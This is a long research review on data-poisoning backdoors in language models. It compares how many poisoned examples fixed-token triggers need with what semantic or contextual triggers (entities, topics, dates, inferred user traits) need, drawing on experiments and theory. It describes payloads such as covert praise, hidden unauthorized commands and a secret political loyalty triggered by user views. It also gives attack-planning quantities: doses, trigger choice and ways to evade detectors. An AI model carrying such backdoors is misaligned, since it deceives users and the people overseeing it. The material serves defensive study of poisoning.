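# Whether semantic and contextual backdoor triggers need more poisoned examples than fixed token triggers

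## What separates a fixed token trigger from a semantic or contextual one?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Large language models are vulnerable to it because of where their training data comes from. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it copied from the public web, where anyone can post. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of instructions paired with suitable responses, and outside contractors or public datasets may supply part of that set. Anyone who can add text to either dataset has some influence over how the model behaves.

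Poisoning can leave a model with a backdoor, which means the model acts normally until some feature of its input, the trigger, switches on a behaviour that the attacker chose, the payload. Suppose a kettle manufacturer slips a few hundred questions containing an odd code word into a fine-tuning dataset, each with an answer that praises its kettle. Users who never type the code word see an ordinary assistant. The manufacturer could instead put the praise into answers to questions about tea. The trigger is then a subject, and users will often set it off without knowing that it exists.

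Harmless backdoors with fixed token triggers exist in real models. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, which has a backdoor from pretraining that makes it switch from English to French when it reads a Latin phrase nine tokens long. (A token is the unit in which a model reads text, usually a word or a piece of one.) The tea version would be more useful to an advertiser, but it is much harder to say whether it would also need more poisoned examples.

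### From a single string to a fact about the user

Triggers range from concrete to abstract. A fixed token trigger, at the concrete end, is one exact string that is usually rare in ordinary text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used three Latin words in some of its experiments. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a row of ten half-width full stops from East Asian typography. A model can detect such a trigger from the presence of certain tokens, which clean text almost never contains.

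An ordinary phrase used as a trigger is still an exact string, but innocent users will sometimes type it. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports tests of nine such phrases, including stock openings of formatted prompts and fragments of medical case notes. Families of strings that share a common element are slightly closer to semantic triggers. Hu and colleagues' second trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, and they tested it on paths that were not in the poisoned examples. The company name stays constant, so the model can still detect the trigger by recognising one word.

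That shortcut disappears when the trigger is an entity under any wording. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a model to take a negative view of Elon Musk whether the prompt gave his full name, his surname or a description such as "the Tesla CEO". No string appears in all of these wordings, or surface forms, so connecting them takes knowledge about the world. They also built a backdoor triggered by a topic, classical music, using prompts about 35 composers and 14 musical concepts. A task, such as translating or summarising, could also be a trigger.

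A semantic trigger is a feature of what a text is about or how it is written, such as an entity, topic, task or style. Style triggers depend on how a prompt is written, regardless of its subject. For example, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) rewrote prompts in Gen-Z slang for *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods.

A contextual trigger is a feature of the situation, such as the date, the deployment environment or something the user has revealed. With a date trigger, the implementation matters a lot. Hughes and colleagues put a sentence naming the year into their prompts, 2027 in the poisoned ones and 2026 in the clean ones, so a model can tell them apart by a single number. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention earlier work in which the trigger is any reference to events after the model's training data ends, so the model has to infer from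 the news in a prompt that the date is later.

At the abstract end, the trigger depends on what the model infers about a person. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to produce the payload only when a conversation gives evidence that the user holds extreme views which, if acted on, would help one specific politician. The evidence may build up over several turns and isn't tied to a particular phrase. In a footnote, Souly and colleagues raise the possibility of a related trigger that identifies a socio-economic group by its shared writing habits.

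### The same words for different triggers

Researchers have not settled on names for these types of trigger. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) divides backdoors into syntactically triggered ones, which respond to specific tokens, and semantically triggered ones, which respond to meaning. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) divides triggers into explicit ones (characters and sentences) and implicit ones (style and sentence structure). Das and colleagues use "syntactic" for inserted tokens, but much of the older literature uses it for grammatical patterns, which the survey classes as implicit.

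The term "semantic trigger" is used even more loosely. Hughes and colleagues apply it to a handful of expressions for Joe Biden, which they place at the start, at the end or at random points of a prompt. The prompt doesn't have to be about Biden, so this trigger is closer to an inserted string with several variants than to a topic. Their benchmark has a separate category for prompts that are about a target person. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses the term for a combination of one to five ordinary keywords that must all appear in the query, in any position. Using more keywords makes accidental activation less likely, but the trigger still depends on which words are present. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it for one specific scene, with its subject, action, object and setting, under any paraphrase. A finding about one of these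 kinds of "semantic trigger" may not hold for another.

The trigger an attacker designs and the trigger a model learns can differ. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that was trained on a longer trigger phrase but reduced it to one token, "RFC", the label for numbered internet standards. The model then responded broadly to similar citations. The same training procedure with a second phrase produced a feature spread over several tokens, which responded only to close variants of that phrase. A model can also learn a more abstract trigger than the one it was trained on. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model trained with one fixed phrase about ducks gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time when shown that phrase and 23.8% of the time when shown a different remark about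 ducks. "Fixed" and "semantic" therefore describe the attacker's design, and only tests with rewordings and lookalikes can establish what the model learned.

### Counting poison

A poisoned example is a training document or instruction-response pair that an attacker wrote or altered. The poison dose is the number of distinct poisoned examples in training. The number of exposures is the dose multiplied by the number of training passes over the data. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of all training data.

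To train the classical-music backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues used 2,375 examples, 500 of them poisoned, and made three passes through the data. That is a dose of 500, 1,500 exposures, and a poisoning rate of 21%.

Poisoning rates aren't always directly comparable, because some researchers count examples and others count tokens. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) gives the usual definition, poisoned samples divided by all training samples, while Hu and colleagues set the attacker's budget as a share of the tokens in the corpus. If poisoned documents are longer than average, the token rate is higher than the sample rate.

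The bigger problem is that one attack can have a higher dose than another but a lower rate. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of several sizes on about twenty tokens of text per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Their 250 poisoned documents, a dose that worked at every size, came to about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. They also trained the larger model with 500 poisoned documents, which works out to roughly 0.00032%. That run had twice the dose of the small model's 250-document run but less than a tenth of the rate.

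Comparing poisoning rates across studies can mislead in the same way. Suppose an entity trigger works at a rate of 1% in a dataset of 2,000 examples, and a rare string works at 0.1% in a dataset of 100,000. The entity trigger took ten times the poisoning rate but only 20 poisoned examples, compared with 100 for the rare string. Experiments can separate these quantities by holding one fixed. Lamerton and Roger kept exposures at about 48,000 while lowering the poisoning rate from 12.5% to 3.125% by adding harmless conversations.

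### What it means for a trigger to "need more"

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. It is a poor measure on its own, because a model that produced the payload on every input would score 100%. It must be paired with the false activation rate, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload appears.

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* shows the difference this makes. For each candidate phrase, the researchers trained a separate poisoned copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model. With phrases that resemble the formatted opening of a prompt, the payload appeared on 94–95% of triggered inputs and 0–18% of the rest. With fragments of medical notes, it appeared on 28–29% of inputs that lacked the trigger. A model poisoned without any trigger produced the payload on 32% of such inputs, so the medical phrases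 did little to limit it to triggered inputs.

The false activation rate also depends on which inputs the tester chooses. Random questions are an easier test than near-miss inputs, which resemble the trigger but should not set it off. Souly and colleagues used strings that were similar to their Latin phrase but distinct from it. Lamerton and Roger used conversations that had the right politician but not the evidence about the user, and others that had that evidence but a different politician.

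A third number matters most for style triggers: how often a clean model gives the attacker's preferred label on triggered inputs. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compares small text classifiers trained with and without poison. When film-review sentences were rewritten as poetry, the clean classifier gave the attacker's preferred label 79% of the time and the poisoned one 93%. With an inserted word as the trigger, the figures were 9% and 100%. The poisoned classifiers' success rates look similar, but the backdoor adds about 14 percentage points in the first case and 91 in the second. The clean rate for poetry is high partly because rewriting a sentence as verse makes it unlike anything in the training data and sometimes changes its sentiment. Shen and colleagues propose subtracting the clean model's rate, which is the right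 correction for any trigger that changes the substance of the input.

These measures can give "needs more" a definite meaning. Let S(n) be the attack success rate at dose n minus the clean model's rate, and let F(n) be the false activation rate. The dose a trigger needs is the smallest n at which S(n) reaches a chosen level while F(n) stays below a chosen limit, say 90% and 5%. A semantic trigger needs more poison than a fixed one if its smallest n is larger. The answer can depend on the chosen levels, since one trigger may reach 50% success at a low dose and then level off, while another needs a higher dose to reach 50% but eventually climbs to 100%. Finding the smallest n requires a dose curve for each trigger, which means training several models at different doses rather than just one.

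### What a fair comparison holds equal

If someone trains one such series with a rare string as the trigger and another with a topic, several other things have to match before we can attribute a difference between the two series to the trigger.

A fair comparison of fixed token triggers with semantic or contextual ones has to use the same payload, meaning the behavior the trigger sets off. Souly and colleagues used two payloads in pretraining, gibberish and a switch from English to German, and had to measure them on different scales. They measured gibberish by how unpredictable the text became, and the language switch by the share of outputs that changed language. The training stage also has to match, because a model learns from a document among billions of words of web text under very different conditions than from a response in a fine-tuning set of 2,000. The number of passes over the training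 data has to match too, because each extra pass shows the model the same poisoned examples again.

A rare string never occurs in clean training data, but a topic or a famous person usually does. Each example where the topic or person appears with normal behaviour is a clean counterexample, and it may weaken the backdoor. Attackers can also add contrastive examples, which resemble the trigger but show normal behaviour, to teach the model what should not activate the backdoor. Two experiments with the same dose of poisoned examples can contain very different numbers of clean counterexamples and contrastive examples.

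Researchers find test prompts the hardest condition to match. Hu and colleagues placed their rare string inside a block of background material attached to a routine task, to imitate text an attacker had planted, but put their file paths in the user's own request. Any gap between the two success rates therefore reflects the placement as well as the trigger. Some mismatch is unavoidable when the trigger is a topic, because changing a question's subject from wind power to Mozart makes it a different question, whereas a tester can add a code word to any question without changing the rest.

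Petrowitsch and colleagues ran a nearly matched comparison of the two trigger types. They fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter model twice, with the same recipe and the same harmless payload, a remark about whales worked into an otherwise normal answer. About a fifth of the training examples were poisoned each time. When the trigger was a string, whales appeared in 94% of triggered answers and 0% of clean ones. When the trigger was classical music, they appeared in 79% and 2%. Both triggers would meet a required success rate of 75%, but only the string would meet 90%. However, the classical-music version also had 252 contrastive examples about other kinds of music, which the string version lacked, and each result comes from one training run at one dose of poisoned data. The experiment doesn't show how many more examples the topic trigger would have needed to reach 94%, or whether any number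 would have been enough.

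## How many poisoned examples does a fixed token trigger need?

The best available estimate is that a rare-string trigger needs between 100 and 250 poisoned documents in pretraining, whatever the size of the training set. Before Souly and colleagues published that result in October 2025, researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) replicated two earlier backdoors under that assumption, altering about 235 million tokens in a corpus of 210 billion. Both backdoors worked, but testing one large amount of poison can't show how little would have been enough. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study contained less than a five-hundredth as many tokens.

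### Pretraining from scratch

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, placing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The trigger was a short tag in angle brackets, and the payload was gibberish.

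To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the continuations. A perplexity of 50 means each token is as hard to guess as one drawn from 50 equally likely options. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because text with that large an increase was visibly degraded.

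The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. Charts published by Anthropic, whose staff took part in the research, show a final rise in perplexity with 250 documents of about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 520 for the other three. With 500 documents, the rise was between about 355 and 460 for all four models, so the smallest model's result was no longer weaker.

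These figures are hard to convert into an attack success rate. An average rise in perplexity doesn't show how many of the 300 excerpts turned into gibberish, so we can't tell whether 250 documents would meet a 90% standard. Three doses also locate the threshold only roughly, though the training curves narrow it a little. In the successful 7- and 13-billion-parameter runs, perplexity began to climb once the model had trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250. The larger models may therefore need only slightly more than 100 documents, the dose that failed.

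### Why the count matters more than the rate

The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest one, and the same 250 poisoned documents still worked. But larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the extra dilution, and Souly and colleagues accept that model size may have helped. The runs on half and twice the usual text are a better test of dilution because they vary the amount of clean data while keeping model size fixed. Across that fourfold range, perplexity started to climb after about the same number of poisoned documents.

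The language-switching experiments covered a wider range of poisoning rates. The researchers resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, from halfway through its original pretraining. The poisoned examples changed language after the Latin trigger. The researchers varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5% by changing how many poisoned examples went into each poisoned batch (the group of examples a model processes before each parameter update) and how often those batches appeared. The attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

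An exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when a larger share of each batch was poisoned. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and concentrating the same number of poisoned examples in fewer batches yields fewer such updates. In another test, they used fully poisoned batches of 1,024 examples and a deliberately low learning rate (the size of each update). The model then needed about four batches, or roughly 4,000 poisoned examples, to learn the backdoor. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one particular set-up. The more general finding is that, within a set-up, the required number hardly changes as the amount of clean data grows.

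### Smaller counts in fine-tuning, with one large exception

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only if the Latin trigger followed them. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo with the language-switching payload. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The model saw each example once, so the number of poisoned examples is also the number of times it was trained on one.

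They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, in which N is the size of the dataset and n is the poison dose:

success rate ≈ (2/N)^(0.9^n)

With no poison, the exponent is 1 and the success rate is 2/N, which is close to zero. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which pushes the success rate towards 100%. The number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate therefore grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of N, which is extremely slow. Increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the data about as well, so the exact shape shouldn't be relied on heavily.

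The learning rate made a much bigger difference. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, cutting it to a sixteenth of its highest setting raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A difference in learning rate alone could therefore easily make two experiments' counts differ by more than a factor of four.

In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found a similarly steady count in models that screen requests for dangerous content. With training sets of about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples, about 32 poisoned examples containing a fixed phrase were enough each time to raise the backdoor's success rate to roughly 100%. The count rose sharply, to 256, only when they paired every poisoned example with a correctly labelled one containing an altered copy of the phrase, probably because the model then had to learn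 a much finer distinction.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* gives a finer dose curve for a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier trained on 546 clean examples plus the poisoned ones. The trigger was a citation of an internet standard. The attack succeeded 2% of the time with 10 poisoned examples, and averaged 31% with 15, 73% with 20 and 94% with 24. Training made between five and six passes over the data, so the model saw the 24 poisoned examples about 135 times in total. By that measure, this attack needed at least as many exposures as the one on GPT-3.5.

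Fine-tuning sometimes needs more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The payload was an unauthorised command that the model issued alongside the correct one. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 reached 90% success, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and success became common only at about 1,000. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

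The threshold of 750 poisoned examples is more than twenty times the number that Bowers and colleagues needed. The payload was harder to learn than a changed label, but the trigger also differed. It was the year given in the system message (the instructions that come before a conversation), and every clean example gave an earlier year. The experiment can't show how many of the extra examples were needed to learn the payload and how many were needed to tell one year from another.

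### What later training does to the backdoor

Most of these counts apply to a model immediately after the poisoned training ends. A backdoor planted in pretraining is of little use to an attacker unless it survives post-training, the later stages that turn the model into a safe assistant.

Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates, and the backdoors' success rate declined slowly. All the backdoors had started at almost 100% success, but some mixtures of poisoned and clean data produced backdoors that faded faster than others. The decline went further in the Llama experiments, where 100,000 clean examples reduced success almost to zero when all the poison had come at the beginning of fine-tuning.

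Training directly against the payload worked much faster. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 models that already had the language-switching backdoor on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. They intended this as a stand-in for safety training, which teaches a model to give harmless answers to harmful requests. It is a demanding test for the backdoor because the examples teach the opposite of the payload, and a developer unaware of the backdoor would have no particular reason to write them.

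The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to implanting a backdoor, and making it last may take more. In the agent pipeline that Hu and colleagues tested, even 2,500 documents with a rare-string trigger had almost no effect after post-training.

### Why a rare string is an easy case

Souly and colleagues don't report how often the tag or the Latin phrase occurs in their clean text, but both are odd enough that they must almost never appear there. Adding more clean text therefore lowers the proportion of poisoned examples but adds almost no examples of the trigger without the backdoor behavior. The same is true of the Llama experiments, because the researchers kept the number of refused harmful requests equal to the number of poisoned examples, and only the number of harmless instructions grew from one dataset to the next.

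With a topic trigger such as classical music, doubling the training set would normally also double the number of clean examples that contain the trigger, so the required number of poisoned examples might rise with the size of the dataset. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Bowers and colleagues established their count for a trigger that also occurs in clean text, so the near-constant number may result partly from using triggers that don't.

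Rare strings also seem to be inherently easy to learn. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted several kinds of test string in pretraining data to see which ones a model would memorise, and it memorised those built on rare tokens first. The small classifier in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* shows a similar difference between two fixed phrases. With 25 poisoned examples, the citation reached 100% success, while a phrase made of common English words averaged 79%. The second phrase was also twice as long, so its common words may not fully explain the gap.

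Simple payloads probably also reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. A model can produce gibberish or switch languages regardless of what the user asked. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had more difficulty with payloads such as inserting flaws into code or bypassing safety guardrails, and that it is unclear whether the near-constant count would hold for those payloads.

Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Poisoning the Genome*, tested three short DNA sequences as triggers in an 800-million-parameter model that reads six letters of DNA as one token. Two passed 80% success by the time poisoned samples made up about 0.55% and 0.8% of the training samples seen. The third, whose final token was the third most common in the corpus, never worked, even at 2%. That token had roughly 31 million ordinary occurrences and about 27,000 poisoned ones, or one poisoned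 use for every 1,150 ordinary ones. For the triggers that worked, the ratios were about one to 220 and one to 250.

The researchers had removed every clean copy of the complete failed trigger, so only clean examples containing parts of it could compete with the poisoned ones. When they swapped the trigger's tokens one at a time in an unpoisoned model, its next-token prediction depended mainly on the final token and much less on the one before. They conclude that the model was in effect learning what follows that final token, and that millions of ordinary examples outweighed the poisoned ones.

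However, how common a trigger's tokens are can't be the whole explanation. Koilakos and colleagues also trained a smaller model that reads DNA one letter at a time, so every token in its triggers was extremely common. A trigger based on the same biological motif succeeded more than 90% of the time in that model with less than 1% of the data poisoned. No single letter could have identified the trigger, so the model must have learned to respond to the combination of letters.

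## Why might an abstract trigger need more examples, or fewer?

Clean training examples that contained the final token of the failed DNA trigger worked against the backdoor. A famous person or a popular topic overlaps with clean text even more, because clean documents contain the whole trigger, not just part of it. This conflict with clean text is the main reason to expect abstract triggers to need more poisoned examples. The attacker may also need examples that cover many wordings and show the model which texts fall outside the topic. On the other hand, an abstract trigger might need fewer examples because a pretrained model can already recognise a topic such as classical music, so the poisoned examples may only have to connect that topic to the payload. Theorists have proved versions of the argument about clean text for simple classifiers. The other arguments are based on indirect experiments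 or on reasoning alone.

### Competition from clean examples

Suppose n poisoned examples and m clean examples contain the same trigger, and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. The payload follows the trigger in every poisoned example and in none of the clean ones. Training penalises a language model by its log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If the model gives the payload probability p whenever it reads the trigger, its total loss on these examples is

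L(p) = −n log p − m log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where its slope, −n/p + m/(1 − p), equals zero. Solving for p gives

p = n/(n + m)

A fully trained model would therefore follow the trigger with the payload as often as the training data did. To reach a chosen p, the attacker needs n = m × p/(1 − p) poisoned examples.

A rare string has no clean mentions, so m is zero and p is 1 for any number of poisoned examples n. For an entity with 10,000 clean mentions, 250 poisoned examples give a p of 250/10,250, or about 2.4%. Raising p to 50% takes 10,000 poisoned examples, and raising it to 90% takes 90,000.

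Single words can fall anywhere in this range. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) reports frequencies of about 0.00008 for "petrichor" and 0.83 for "you" in the chat dataset UltraChat. The table applies the formula to both words, the rare string, and the entity, using 100,000 texts.

| Trigger | Clean examples (m) | Payload probability with 250 poisoned examples | Poisoned examples for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
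| String absent from clean text | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Word as rare as "petrichor" | 8 | 97% | 72 |
| Entity with 10,000 mentions | 10,000 | 2.4% | 90,000 |
| Word as common as "you" | 83,000 | 0.3% | 747,000 |

An attacker might still choose a common word, because a detector can find a rare one more easily. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) retrained a backdoor with the trigger "function", which occurs in 15% of the clean coding instructions. At that rate, 10,000 clean instructions would include 1,500 counterexamples, and the formula would require 13,500 poisoned examples for 90%.

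The attack success rate also depends on the decoding method. A model that samples from its probabilities would produce a payload with a 2.4% probability about 2.4% of the time. A model that always takes the most likely continuation would almost never produce it, but would do so nearly every time once p passed 50%. The switch can come earlier because normal replies vary in wording and split the remaining probability. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) uses a similar majority threshold for learners that simply minimise their training mistakes. An adversary has to corrupt more than half of the examples in a region of the input space to change such a learner's answer there.

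### How closely real models follow the formula

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models reproduce training frequencies by training them from scratch on maths problems, with half of the worked solutions correct and half wrong. When the wrong answers all followed one false rule, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct answer 49.3–50.7% of the probability that the two answers shared, close to the 50% that the formula predicts. When the errors were random, the correct answer got 54.5–56.8%. Poisoned examples resemble the single-rule case because they all show the same payload. But a consistent rule doesn't always get its full share. Another false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, got about 44% in a model with 86 million parameters.

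Conflicting associations can also coexist in a model. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued training language models on biographies of fictional people. For 1,000 of these people, there were two versions of the biography that disagreed on one fact. When a model was trained on only one version, its predictions became steadily more certain through the layers, whereas with both versions they became uncertain again in the last few layers as the competing answers gained probability. If a backdoor works similarly, poisoned examples about a famous person would add a second response without erasing the normal one.

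Frequency has a much weaker effect in some models than in others. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) varied how often continued training associated a person with a particular institution. More exposure pushed the answers in the same direction in all nine runs, but the average effect was about ten times larger in Ministral than in Llama. The formula may therefore predict the direction of the effect correctly but give a badly wrong estimate of how many examples are needed.

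Its weakest assumption is that poisoned and clean contexts look alike. An entity might have 10,000 clean mentions, with only 100 in chatbot questions and the rest in news reports. If the poisoned examples are also chatbot questions, and the model distinguishes these from news reports, the effective m is 100. With 250 poisoned examples, the predicted payload probability then rises from 2.4% to 71%.

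The DNA experiments by Koilakos and colleagues show how much such separation can matter. Two of their triggers succeeded, although the formula predicts a success rate below 0.5% for each when applied to the final token alone. The preceding tokens must have helped the model distinguish poisoned uses from ordinary ones.

Separation can also work against the attacker. If all the poisoned examples share an unusual style, the model may learn to respond to the topic only when it appears in that style. The backdoor would then work on test prompts written like the poisoned examples but fail on real users' questions.

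The formula also describes only the end result of training, not how quickly the model reaches it. With m = 0, it predicts complete success from a single poisoned example, whereas Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few. The number of poisoned examples a rare string needs therefore reflects the time the model takes to learn an association that almost no clean examples contradict, and clean counterexamples would add to that time.

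The training stage also matters. An entity's clean mentions in the pretraining data shape the model that enters fine-tuning, but they no longer contribute to the loss. The only clean mentions that do are those in the fine-tuning set, and there may be very few of them. The same entity could therefore be much easier to install as a trigger in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

### What the theorems prove

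A backdoor conflicts with clean data only where a clean example contains the trigger but has a label other than the attacker's. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves a bound on the error this conflict causes. If a clean classifier is changed to give the attacker's label whenever the trigger is present, its error rate on clean data rises by at most the probability of drawing such an example. When the trigger is rare, rejecting the backdoor would therefore gain almost no accuracy on clean data. The proof doesn't depend on chemistry, but it concerns an idealised classifier and doesn't show how much poisoned data training would need to produce one.

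Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, do give a number of poisoned examples. They define a classifier's memorisation capacity as, roughly, the number of extra regions of the input space in which it could give arbitrary answers and still label all ordinary data correctly. They prove that a backdoor needs spare capacity of this kind, and that one unit of it is enough if the attacker's trigger can use it. A sufficient number of poisoned examples is then of the order of

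(V + log(1/δ))/ε

where ε is the failure rate that the attacker will tolerate on triggered inputs, δ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. The size of the clean dataset doesn't appear in this expression. Four years before Souly and colleagues' experiments, Manoj and Blum had therefore identified conditions under which the count of poisoned examples matters and their share of the data does not.

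In the simplest case, a trigger activates a feature that clean data never activate. This describes a rare string well, but not a topic. Clean data may already include ordinary texts about classical music, paired with normal responses. No model can match all of those responses and also produce the payload on indistinguishable inputs. Manoj and Blum give the extreme example of linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary and have no spare capacity if clean data fill the whole input region.

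A topic backdoor may still be possible in practice. Manoj and Blum count an attack as successful only if some model fits every clean and poisoned example perfectly. An attacker whose poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones would fail that test, but the trained model would still produce the payload. Their framework also assumes two classes and a learner that finds the model with the fewest training errors. For a network with billions of parameters, V is so large that the expression gives no useful estimate of how many poisoned examples are needed.

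Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, study triggers that overlap with clean data to varying degrees. They treat each input as a list of numbers, or vector, and the trigger as a fixed vector that the attacker adds to it. For many common loss functions, their upper bound on the model's error on triggered inputs has the form

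(R + C × h)/ρ

Here R is the model's ordinary prediction error on the poisoned dataset, C is a constant and ρ is the poisoning rate. The quantity h measures the overlap as the proportion of clean inputs that lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from their class average, along the trigger's direction. A larger h weakens the attacker's guarantee. Because ρ divides the whole sum, the same overlap weakens the guarantee more at a low poisoning rate.

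Wang and colleagues prove that if clean inputs follow a bell curve in every direction, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction where the inputs vary least. If clean inputs don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length along it succeeds, and this result extends to generative models. In their simulation with 100 training points, 20% of them poisoned, the error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction of least variation, which was at right angles to the line between the two class averages.

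A rare string resembles an unused direction, and a popular topic resembles a direction in which clean data vary widely. The theorem supports the idea that topics are harder triggers only by analogy, because changing a prompt's topic doesn't add the same vector to every prompt. The theorem also assumes that the poisoning rate ρ stays fixed as the dataset grows. For Souly and colleagues' largest model with 250 poisoned documents, dividing by ρ multiplies R by 625,000, so the bound is useless unless R is very small. Wang and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed as the poisoning rate shrinks towards zero.

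*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under stated conditions, a single poisoned sample is very likely to install a backdoor in linear models and in a common type of neural network. If the clean data have no component in the poisoned sample's direction, a poisoned linear model also behaves exactly like a clean one on ordinary inputs. For a linear classifier, though, the guarantee requires the sample's numerical values to be larger as the training set grows, to compensate for there being only one poisoned sample. Text offers no obvious equivalent, since an attacker can't scale up a word in the same way.

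*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) addresses language-model pretraining directly, but it models how general quality declines as the poisoning rate rises, with no trigger involved. None of these results shows how many poisoned examples a topic trigger would need in a language model.

### Covering the wordings and finding the boundary

The attacker may need poisoned examples for each way of referring to an entity. Suppose one wording takes 250 examples and the attacker wants five wordings to work. The total is 1,250 if the model learns each wording separately, but still 250 if it treats all five as the same entity from the start. The actual number depends on how much the model transfers from one wording to the next.

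Models sometimes generalize little beyond the exact trigger they were trained on. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned an 80-million-parameter model to classify film reviews, using 181 poisoned reviews that contained a three-word phrase. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with the full phrase and 21% of the time with one word from it. A model fine-tuned without poison misclassified 10% of the same kind of reviews. But the test used a fragment of the phrase rather than a paraphrase, and a small model may generalize across different wordings less well than a large one.

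Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found much broader triggers in image classifiers. They argue that a trigger which survives small disturbances must have alternatives, because many different inputs lead to the same region of the model's internal representation. Defences reduced the original trigger's success to the level of random guessing, but other patterns still worked more than 90% of the time. If paraphrases also lead to the same region inside a language model, an attacker wouldn't need to include every one in the poisoned examples. However, Abad and colleagues found their patterns with a search algorithm designed to reach the target label, which ordinary rewording is not designed to do.

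If a trigger transfers broadly, the model also has to learn where it stops. Poisoned examples about Elon Musk are equally consistent with a trigger for Musk, for technology executives or for rich people. Clean examples about other executives can rule out the broader readings, and so can contrastive examples from the attacker. Bowers and colleagues' experiment with near-misses showed that a sharper boundary can take many more examples even for a fixed phrase. An attacker who doesn't mind accidental activation can do without many of them.

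Rarity alone doesn't give a trigger a sharp boundary either. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, the short medical phrases that leaked heavily were rare in samples of pretraining text, while the long, formatted phrases that leaked less had some components that were more common. The researchers conclude that a trigger's length seems to matter more than its rarity, although their long phrases also differed from the short ones in format and position.

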